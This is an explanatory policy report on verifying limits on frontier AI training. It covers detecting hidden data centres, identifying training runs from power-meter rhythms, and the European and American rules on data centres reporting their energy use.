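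These percentages are not detection rates. Epoch prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity may be easy to find. But most owners of the listed sites were not hiding them, and many had announced them.

The search for a data centre usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and read that some were in Madison County. Its researchers looked through satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of newly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory, they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together. Epoch AI judged that a finished building at Huawei's Horinger site was in operation, partly because the image showed its cooling fans moving.

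Permits add details that satellite images can't show. Most American data centres need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit documents may give the number and size of the generators, the address and the owner. But local governments differ in what they publish, and many sites outside the United States have no permits online. Epoch also acknowledges that it misses many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing power.

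Satellite images are better for following a known site than for discovering one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Colossus 1 had permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. The IEA's satellite tracking of planned American projects also followed known sites, which developers had already announced.

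Searching by satellite without leads is hard partly because of the cost. The Federation's report puts commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering the United States once would cost about $150 million at the lowest price. Free images can show newly cleared land, but they are too coarse to show a row of generators. Photographing only the 52 flagged sites in the example would cost $260,000, even at $5,000 an image. Grid data could therefore be most useful for deciding where to point the satellites.

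### The 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW and might fail below that. The figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. He tested no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many other buildings the software would wrongly flag.

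The equipment on the outside of the buildings gives an independent reason to expect a limit of about this size. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of these towers is unusual beside such a small building. At 1 MW, the operator would probably use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. On-site generation and deliberate concealment make detection harder at any size. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

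Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The 90-day run in the earlier example draws 42 MW, well above the limit, but that margin will shrink. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the run will need less than 10 MW in a little over four years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model would need only 10 MW after one year.

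### Chip records and informants

Sales records can reveal that chips are missing even when nobody knows where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Tracing is easier because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

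Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This rough guess gives an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is loose, since a million H100s could carry out about 30 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

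Ownership records also don't show where the chips are, but they become more useful alongside other records. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's imports of AI chips with the needs of its declared data centres. If imports far exceed those needs, investigators have a reason to examine large electricity customers in that region first.

An informant can reveal the location directly. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would do so. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. The 1% is invented, and a government running a secret project would choose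 loyal staff and watch them, so the true chances could be much lower.

Rewards might make informants more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people shared $83 million for reporting misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. Rewards do little for people who can't safely contact inspectors, so Wasil's and Baker's teams also recommend regular in-person meetings with employees.

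### Finding buildings or tracking chips

Researchers disagree about how much any treaty should rely on finding hidden sites. Wasil and colleagues are the most hopeful about power data and include energy monitoring among ten verification methods. They acknowledge that coarse readings may reveal only large violations, and recommend combining methods so that one can catch what another misses. The base-rate example supports that advice, since adding a second test removed far more false alarms than any plausible improvement to the first would have.

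Scher and Thiergart would prioritise tracking chips over monitoring power use. They estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to detect from power data. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 H100s. If developers learn to train one model across many distant sites, each site could stay below the detection limit. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical for governments, even if it costs 30% more than training in one place. Tracking chips from the factory avoids the problem, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. They also recommend monitoring data centre construction.

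Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade each of them. For finding hidden sites, they give more weight to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, which can all work even if training is spread over many small sites. They admit that nobody knows how reliable these methods would be. Power data would mainly be useful for checking tips.

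Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. A smaller hidden site gives off weaker signals and there are more innocent buildings it could be mistaken for, while a monitored chip stays monitored however small its site is.

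The comparison somewhat favours the other two parts. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that thorough monitoring would work, although some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and they leave out legal and political obstacles. Their conclusion about detection is more secure, because it depends on cooling equipment and on counts of similar loads. They also point out that if every new chip were monitored, inspectors would have to search only for chips hidden before the treaty began. Those chips would matter less each year as newer ones outperformed them.

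The usefulness of grid data depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. On H100s, a run of that size would need about 420 MW for 90 days, and a single site drawing that much power would be very hard to miss. Another proposal would monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s. Sixteen H100s would draw about 21 kW, as much as 19 American homes, which is too little for any grid data to pick out.

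## Can a power meter tell whether a known data centre is training a model?

Inspectors can fit their own meter to a known data centre's power supply and read it many times a second. In simulations, such a meter reliably distinguishes large training runs from ordinary inference. The method's developers have not yet tried it at a real site, and some other kinds of work would also be mistaken for training.

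### Why training has a rhythm

Developers usually train a large model by dividing each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip runs the model on its share and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange their results, update the parameters and start on the next batch. All of them must wait for the exchange, so they work and pause together. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) that a chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating and can fall close to its idle power during the exchange. The whole site's power therefore rises and falls, often about once a second, although some jobs take tens of seconds per cycle.

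These swings can be large. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that an H100 draws 700 watts when working and 100 when idle. Losses in the power supply raise the 600-watt difference to 667 watts at the grid, so 100,000 chips switching between the two states together would change the load by 67 MW. Estimates of the typical drop in power vary widely. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a fall of about 30%, while *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth the swings, puts it at 80 to 95% for large clusters with modern chips.

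Inference normally lacks this rhythm. Its requests come from unrelated users at different times, and Scher and Thiergart point out that chips working on separate batches don't need to exchange results. Fluctuations in the chips' power use therefore mostly average out across a site.

### Following a line that drifts

Engineers can break any power record down into oscillations of different frequencies, measured in hertz (Hz, cycles per second). A graph of their strengths, called a spectrum, makes a regular rhythm easy to see. A training run whose power use repeats every 1.1 seconds produces a tall, narrow peak, or "line", at about 0.9 Hz, while ordinary inference produces a broad spread of frequencies with no such line.

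But the line's frequency changes, because each cycle lasts until the slowest chip finishes. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. In a spectrum of the full record, the line then spreads across many frequencies and may disappear into the background.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, deal with this by using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They cut a five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculate a spectrum for each. They divide the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 narrow bins and compare the power in each bin with the median for that frame. The computer then looks for the path through the frames, one bin per frame, with the highest score:

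score = (total brightness along the path − number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

Brightness is the natural logarithm of a bin's power divided by the frame's median. The penalty for moving lets the path follow a slow drift but stops it from jumping between random bright spots. Moving one bin aside for a single frame and back again subtracts two points, so it raises the path's score only if that bin is more than 7.4 times (e²) as powerful as the one on the direct path.

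Even a record that contains only noise has a best path, so the researchers set a threshold for the path's score. In one example, the best path through an inference record scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

### What the simulations found

Kimpson and his co-authors had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. One large training run used 90% of the peak power for AI computing, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. For comparison, they replaced the large run with inference and kept the small jobs. They generated 200 five-minute records for each case and set the threshold so that no more than 1% of the inference records would trigger an alarm.

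The tracking method detected every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the average rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 59% when it drifted slightly and 23% when it drifted moderately.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per record, a site doing only inference would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute records. The verifier can avoid most of these by combining the evidence from many records. When Kimpson and colleagues did this for 2,000 simulated days of inference, only three days produced a false alarm. That calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently, but a harmless pattern in a real site's power use might cause them repeatedly for weeks.

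The simulated training is more believable than the simulated inference. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, including a rhythm near 1 Hz and calculation phases that fill 55 to 80% of each cycle. They could not check it closely against data from whole sites, which companies keep private. Kimpson and his co-authors built the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with measured power.

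The simulated inference was deliberately noisy, with stronger fluctuations than training in the range searched. The simulation also treated inference as one large system. If a site ran 100 independent systems of equal size, their fluctuations would partly cancel and be only a tenth as large relative to the site's total power. Real inference could therefore be easier to tell from training than simulated inference, provided it has no rhythm of its own.

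### Which meters are fast enough

In the simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect training reliably. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when the meter took 20 readings a second but averaged each over a full second, because a one-second average covers a whole cycle and the high and low phases cancel out.

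Most electricity records are far too coarse to show whether a data centre is training a model. The table shows how many cycles of a 1 Hz rhythm pass between readings. The figures for utilities' scheduling data come from Choukse and colleagues, and those for grid instruments come from *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026).

| Record | Time between readings | Cycles between readings | Can it show the rhythm? |
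|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | 30 days | 2.6 million | No |
| Hourly meter | 1 hour | 3,600 | No |
| Utility scheduling data | 5–15 minutes | 300–900 | No |
| Ordinary grid control system | 1–5 seconds | 1–5 | Unreliably at best |
| Slowest adequate meter in the simulations | half a second | 0.5 | Yes |
| Phasor measurement unit | 1/120 to 1/30 second | under 0.04 | Yes |

Analysis cannot recover the rhythm from hourly or monthly totals. But many utilities already own phasor measurement units, which track fast changes in voltage and current on the transmission grid. Chatterjee and colleagues consider these units highly effective from 0.1 to 2 Hz, which covers the whole range the tracking method searches. A utility with one at a data centre's substation might already have suitable records.

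Even a meter that takes many readings a second can record a rapid oscillation at the wrong frequency. In October 2024 a cryptocurrency mine in Texas caused an oscillation of about 23 Hz and 50 MW, which a phasor unit reporting 30 times a second showed as 7.5 Hz and 25 MW. Similarly, a meter that took 20 readings a second without filtering out faster changes would show a 19 Hz oscillation as 1 Hz, in the middle of the range the verifier searches for signs of training.

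### Measuring closer to the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

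The probe picks up a different signal than the site meter does. A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so its power varies little from one training cycle to the next. The main sign of training is a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step, and nothing similar happens in inference.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave the software no examples of training. It had only recordings of an H200 idling and running inference, and it flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on complete and honest recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left out the recordings of idling, the alarm was on for nearly all the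 time the chip was idle.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into the chip instead of a probe. They read the counters, which include power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Across nine types of Nvidia chip, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second is enough because the classifier can use how much memory a job takes and how hard the chip works, as well as the rhythm. But the operator's software reads the counters and could report false values, so the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware before an inspector could trust the readings.

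| Study | What it measured | Readings per second | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | 20 (2 are enough) | Simulated site | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
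| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on the chip | 1 | Nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers tested them on different workloads and counted errors differently. Detection is generally less accurate when operators disguise their work, although many disguises also make training slower or less efficient.

Measuring at the chip also requires more equipment and produces more false alarms. The 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example uses about 32,500 H100s, so monitoring every chip would take about 32,500 probes instead of one or a few site meters. If each probe gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, together they would give about 3,700 an hour. A verifier would have to ignore single alarms and look for alarms on many chips at the same time. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it comes from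 one alarm on one chip.

### A rhythm on Virginia's grid

The best public evidence that such rhythms reach the grid comes from Dominion Energy, the Virginia utility. In July 2025, after a transmission line went out of service, its engineers noticed power on another line swinging by 10 to 15 MW. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) used about a year of fast measurements to trace the swings to the normal operation of a 100 MW data centre. The engineers had first suspected that the grid had become unstable, but the outage had only concentrated the data centre's swings on one line.

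The site's rhythm was 0.4 Hz at the time, but it had been 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and was most often 0.2 Hz. Each rhythm lasted at least several days. This supports the idea that a meter outside the building can detect a data centre's rhythm, and that a verifier should expect the rhythm to change. It doesn't show that the meter can identify training, because Mishra and colleagues don't say what the computers were doing.

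The simulated search range also seems too narrow. A line at 0.2 Hz falls below the range's lower limit of 0.3 Hz, so the tracking method would miss it unless weaker lines at multiples of 0.2 Hz, such as 0.4 or 0.6 Hz, were strong enough to detect. A verifier could search lower frequencies, but only with longer frames.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to inference without a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that were not training but had a similar cycle, including a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests arriving in regular bursts. They tried three more elaborate classifiers, which all separated training from ordinary inference perfectly but mistook each of the five loads for training at least 97% of the time.

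Some of these loads could plausibly occur at an honest operator's site. A company that runs a model over millions of stored documents may process them in equal batches, with a pause after each. Servers that only read users' prompts can also develop a regular cycle when busy. Chips' own power controllers matter less at a large site. On one Nvidia A100 they made power fluctuate at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, but controllers on separate chips aren't synchronised. With 10,000 chips, a synchronised training swing is 10,000 times as large as on one chip, while the controllers' combined swing is only about 100 times as large.

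A faster meter would not solve the problem, because no analysis can separate two kinds of work that produce the same power record. The verifier could keep a list of periodic power patterns known to come from harmless work at each site, or set the threshold using records from times when the site was certainly not training. Both options require access to the site, and the second also requires some other way of knowing that the site was not training.

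### Batteries and reinforcement learning

Honest operators have good reason to remove the rhythm in their power use, because large swings can damage generators and disturb the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that the utility Southern Company limits a data centre's power fluctuations to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the Texas grid operator has proposed that large loads should not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. For a 1 GW site, 10 MW is a swing of 1%, compared with about 30% in the simulated training.

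Operators can meet such limits by giving chips filler work during pauses, by setting a minimum power level, or by charging batteries or capacitors during pauses and discharging them while the chips calculate. The first two methods waste energy. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, keeping chips above 90% of their rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. These measures are coming into use. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks with built-in smoothing, and Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes filler software that the company has tested on real training jobs.

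Kimpson and colleagues tested partial smoothing but not storage large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. This works well for a large battery beside the building. But Choukse and colleagues conclude that the best place for storage is inside each rack, where a verifier would need many more meters and much closer access.

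Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and act as agents, is a different problem because it mixes training with inference. The model first generates many answers, which is inference, and software then grades them and uses the grades to update the model's parameters. Suppose a site spends four minutes generating answers for every minute of updating. The training rhythm would fill only a fifth of each five-minute record, but the tracking method averages its score over the whole record.

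Kimpson and his co-authors don't model reinforcement learning, and it isn't among the categories of training that Rahman and Tajdari list. Their detection rates are therefore better evidence about pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data) than about the full process developers now use to produce a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart warn that new ways of spreading training across distant sites could also weaken the rhythm.

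### What a detected run leaves unknown

Even a correct detection shows only that some model is probably in training. The frequency of the line depends on the model's size, the batch size, the chips and the network, so very different runs can share a frequency. The frequency also doesn't show how much computing a run uses in total, which an inspector can estimate only roughly from energy use. If a site has permission to fine-tune models or train small ones, the meter may detect a line without showing whether the run that produced it is permitted.

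The power record also contains nothing about the model's abilities or purpose. Training a weather model could produce the same power pattern as training a model that designs viruses on the same chips, and so could a failed run whose developer later deletes the result. To learn either, inspectors would have to read the developer's records or test the finished model. The meter is most useful at a site whose operator has declared that it does no training, because any confirmed training run would contradict the declaration.

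## What must data centres report about their energy use, and who sees it?

An inspector needs the operator's consent or a legal power to fit a meter at a data centre. Governments already collect some energy data from these sites, but for energy statistics and grid planning. The European Union has required yearly reports from individual data centres since 2024, and the United States plans a national survey for 2027. The European rules don't require sites to report how many AI chips they have, and the agency running the American survey would be barred from giving a site's answers to an AI regulator.

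### Europe's yearly reports

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires reports from data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. That is enough for about 440 H100s at the 1.135 kW per chip used in the earlier example. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

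In a 2024 regulation, the European Commission set out what data centre operators must report. Operators give the site's owner, location, type, floor area and installed computing power. They also report its yearly energy and water use, renewable energy, reused heat, data traffic, storage capacity and a measure of its servers' capacity. They list the energy used by computing equipment separately, so the Commission can calculate a site's PUE, which analysts elsewhere have to assume.

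Under the directive, operators must publish much of this information themselves, except for trade secrets. The Commission's public database gives only totals for each country and the whole EU, and officials keep the figures for individual sites confidential. An outsider could learn how much electricity Ireland's reporting data centres used in total, but not how much each one used. An official with access could list all the sites large enough for a frontier training run, but not the chips inside them.

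### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

The United States first tried to collect similar data from cryptocurrency miners. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, ordered 82 mining companies to report their electricity use every month for six months. Congress had created the agency's forerunner in 1976, during energy shortages (ARI, *Information is Power*, 2026). EIA can legally compel energy companies and large energy users to answer its questions.

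Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, however, a federal agency that plans a survey must normally invite public comments twice, for 60 and then 30 days, and get approval from the White House budget office. An agency can skip the comments in an emergency. EIA skipped them, arguing that a rising Bitcoin price and cold winter weather could together strain the grid.

Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in February. In *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*, they argued that there was no emergency and that the survey would force them to reveal confidential business information. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey within days. The government then settled, and EIA agreed to drop the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had already received and ask for comments before it tried again.

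The judge never made a final ruling on EIA's power to question miners, and the settlement left the agency free to propose an ordinary survey. The case therefore limits how fast EIA can collect data more than what it can collect. Speed matters for monitoring AI because a developer could start and finish a 90-day training run during the two comment periods.

### The planned survey of data centres

EIA has taken the slower route with data centres. In March 2026 it announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA 2026). It asked 196 companies about at least one site each. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA listed questions on yearly electricity use, on-site generation, floor space, PUE, cooling and servers, though each site would receive only some of them (EIA 2026). The agency planned a second round of pilots in at least three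 more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that the pilots cover only a fraction of American data centres. If companies can choose which site to describe, they will probably choose one they run well. EIA intends to use the pilots to test survey questions, which is sensible, but they can't support a national estimate.

EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. Collection would start in 2027 with data for 2026. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) adds that the definition of a data centre includes cooling and backup power, and campuses whose buildings share them. Comments are open until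 26 January 2027.

The proposal doesn't list the survey's questions or specify whether companies must answer them. A voluntary survey could improve national statistics, but it would be nearly useless for finding a developer that wanted to hide its activity.

Even a mandatory survey would not help an AI regulator much. EIA would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 and publish only totals. That law forbids officials from using an identifiable company's answers for regulation or law enforcement without the company's consent, and anyone who deliberately leaks them can go to prison. A regulator could see from EIA's tables that consumption in Texas had risen, but EIA could not tell it which site had caused the increase. To get data on individual sites, the regulator would need Congress to give it the power to collect the data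 itself.

### What utilities will report

Some data will soon come from utilities instead. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). The law mostly concerns construction permits and grid costs, and *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) described it as a major boost for the AI boom. But it also requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centres separately, according to a sponsor's fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). 商傳媒 reports that the EIA must add computing sites to Form 861, its yearly questionnaire for utilities.

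These figures will come from utilities' billing meters, so a data centre's operator can't easily falsify them. They will leave out power generated on site, and each utility's total will combine all its data centres. But EIA publishes Form 861 data for each utility, so if a small utility serves only one data centre, the new figure could reveal that site's yearly electricity purchases unless EIA withholds it.

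The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, has also approved a proposal that requires utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, 商傳媒 reports. This register comes closer than any other American measure to a list of possible frontier training sites. A training run like Grok 4's, at about 130 MW, would need a registered site if it took place in one location on grid power. The 42 MW run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example could take place at a site below the 50 MW threshold.

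Congress has considered stricter reporting. Senator Hawley's *GRID Act* (2026) would require existing data centres that use the grid to apply for a certificate, and the Energy Department would study how much each one adds to peak demand. According to congress.wiki's summary, the Clean Cloud Act would require yearly reports from large computing sites and utilities. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

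Another proposal in the U.S. Congress would have operators tell state governments how much energy they used each month, how they generated any power on site and how much they expected to use over the next five years. Monthly figures would improve AI monitoring because a 90-day training run at a site with little other work would appear as about three months of high consumption.

Local governments can also require reporting, because they grant building permits. AI Now Institute's *Oversight*, a set of policy proposals from a research group critical of the industry, recommends that they make monthly public reports a condition of approval. The reports would show whether a data centre uses more power than its utility agreed to supply. Phoenix, Arizona, already asks developers for a letter in which the utility commits to supplying the power, but the city cannot check compliance once the data centre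 opens.

### Gaps in the public record

Existing local rules make very little information about data centres' energy use public. EDNA's *Public Data On Data Centre Energy Use* (2025), a review for an international programme on efficient appliances, found published data on individual data centres in only 12 American states, counties and cities. France published national totals. The American data came from rules that require owners of large buildings to report the buildings' energy use, whatever the buildings contain.

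Together these schemes recorded about 3 TWh in 2022. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites an estimate of 176 TWh for all American data centres in 2023, so the public records covered less than 2% of consumption. No jurisdiction had reliable data for more than 70 sites in any year. EDNA attributes these gaps to the small reach of the rules, owners' failure to report, and inconsistent categories.

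The schemes mainly publish energy use per square metre, which varied widely between sites. EDNA could not explain the variation because the records don't give a data centre's type, capacity or utilisation. The figure could still help identify AI data centres if their owners report it. A 10 MW AI data centre in a building of 2,000 square metres would use nearly 44,000 kWh per square metre a year at full power, while the typical values EDNA charted were all below 6,000.

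EDNA also found that natural gas supplied more than 5% of the energy at many data centres, possibly because they had fuel cells or ran their backup generators. A utility's electricity records would miss that energy. EDNA recommends separate reporting rules for data centres, with penalties and published compliance rates. Operators would report their computing capacity, their utilisation, and the energy used by computing equipment and by the building. Those figures would replace some of the weakest assumptions in forecasts, such as Berkeley Lab's assumption about the utilisation of inference servers.

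Company sustainability reports, which Kamiya and Coroamă used for their global estimate, cover far more electricity but seldom list data centres separately. Meta has gone further than most by publishing yearly electricity use for individual campuses. Even so, readers can't tell from these reports how much electricity went to AI or which chips used it. Electricity use is even harder to track for a developer that rents computing, because it may appear only in the cloud company's total.

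### What a regulator of frontier training would need

The table compares the main sources with what a regulator would need to identify sites capable of frontier training and estimate what they could do. The EIA column relies partly on the pilots because the agency hasn't published the final questions.

| Information needed | EU reports | Proposed EIA survey | US utilities' Form 861 | Company reports |
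|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Yes | Utility's area only | Sometimes |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capacity | Installed computing power | Probably | No | Rarely |
| Number and type of AI chips | No | Unclear; pilots ask about servers | No | Rarely |
| Time resolution | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| On-site generation | Renewable energy | Probably | No | Sometimes |
| Independent checks of chips | No | None proposed | No | No |
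| Who sees figures for a single site | Officials | EIA's statisticians | Usually nobody | The public, if published |

Yearly figures are a serious weakness because they can hide a training run. The example run draws 42 MW for 90 days and uses 91 GWh, the same yearly total as a site that draws a steady 10.4 MW and never trains a model. The figures also arrive late. A run that began in January 2026 would appear in EIA's first survey a year or more afterwards, when the developer could already have released the model.

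Adding chip counts to the reports would help more than finer energy data, because a regulator could use the counts to calculate the most computing a site could do. The regulator would still need to inspect sites or compare their declarations with suppliers' records, since an operator willing to hide a training run would presumably also underreport its chips.

### Should data centres disclose more?

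Grid planners have the clearest need for more information. ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure* notes that a utility can see a data centre's total load but not how much of it goes to computing and how much to cooling. The split matters because cooling demand rises in a heat wave, while computing demand may jump when a company releases a new model. In 2024, 60 data centres in Virginia suddenly went offline, and grid operators had to take emergency action to prevent wider outages. ARI wants Congress to require the EIA to collect a standard breakdown of each site's energy use, including power sources and backup systems.

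Reporting would also make undeclared sites easier to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 large, steady loads, only about one in 29 flagged sites was an undeclared AI data centre. If reliable registration had already accounted for 900 of the innocent loads, the same test would produce about five false alarms instead of 50, and roughly one in four flagged sites would be an undeclared AI data centre. The benefit depends on someone checking the registrations, because otherwise an operator could register an AI data centre as something harmless.

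Companies object that energy data would give away commercial secrets. This concern is reasonable for detailed figures, because a rival who knew a site's chips and its hourly power use could estimate its computing capacity and perhaps see when a training run began. ARI proposes that a third party anonymise the data before EIA publishes them. This would satisfy grid planners who need regional patterns, but an AI regulator has to know which site the data describe. It would be better to give the regulator each site's figures in confidence and publish only totals, much as tax authorities receive companies' accounts without publishing them.

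Security is a harder problem. Epoch AI's public catalogue already shows where many large data centres are, so keeping locations secret protects little. A single database of every site's chips, power connections and backup generation would be much more useful to a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service. A government could limit access and store the chip counts separately, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

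Basic reporting costs a negligible amount compared with building a data centre. EIA expects its survey to take companies 12,200 hours a year in total, at a cost of about $1.16 million, or $827 per response. Even a 1 MW advanced AI data centre costs $40 million or more to build, on the IEA's figures. Monthly reports, chip inventories and inspections would cost more, but a government could limit them to the largest sites.

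Much of the information local officials lack is already in utilities' files, but confidentiality agreements can keep it from the public. The AI Now Institute wants the federal government to ban these agreements in proceedings before utilities and regional grid operators. If a ban proves impossible, the institute proposes denying developers who insist on secrecy preferential electricity rates or access to the interconnection queue. Denying access to the queue could work well where grid connections are scarce, since a developer who refused to identify itself would have to wait or generate its own power.

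## Should limits on frontier training depend on power?

A limit in megawatts would weaken every year, because new chips do more computing with the same power. None of the main treaty proposals uses one. An American bill from March 2026 contains a power threshold, but it would restrict building data centres, not training runs.

### What rules and proposals count

The United States formerly required developers to report any single training run that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the requirement did not stop them from going ahead with the run.

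The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a computing threshold with tests of what a model can do. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules. On H100s, a 90-day run of that size draws about 4 MW, well below the 10 MW at which satellites reliably reveal a site.

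The permanent ban depends on a system's abilities instead. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The bill also bans systems with any of several "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to deceive humans or help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

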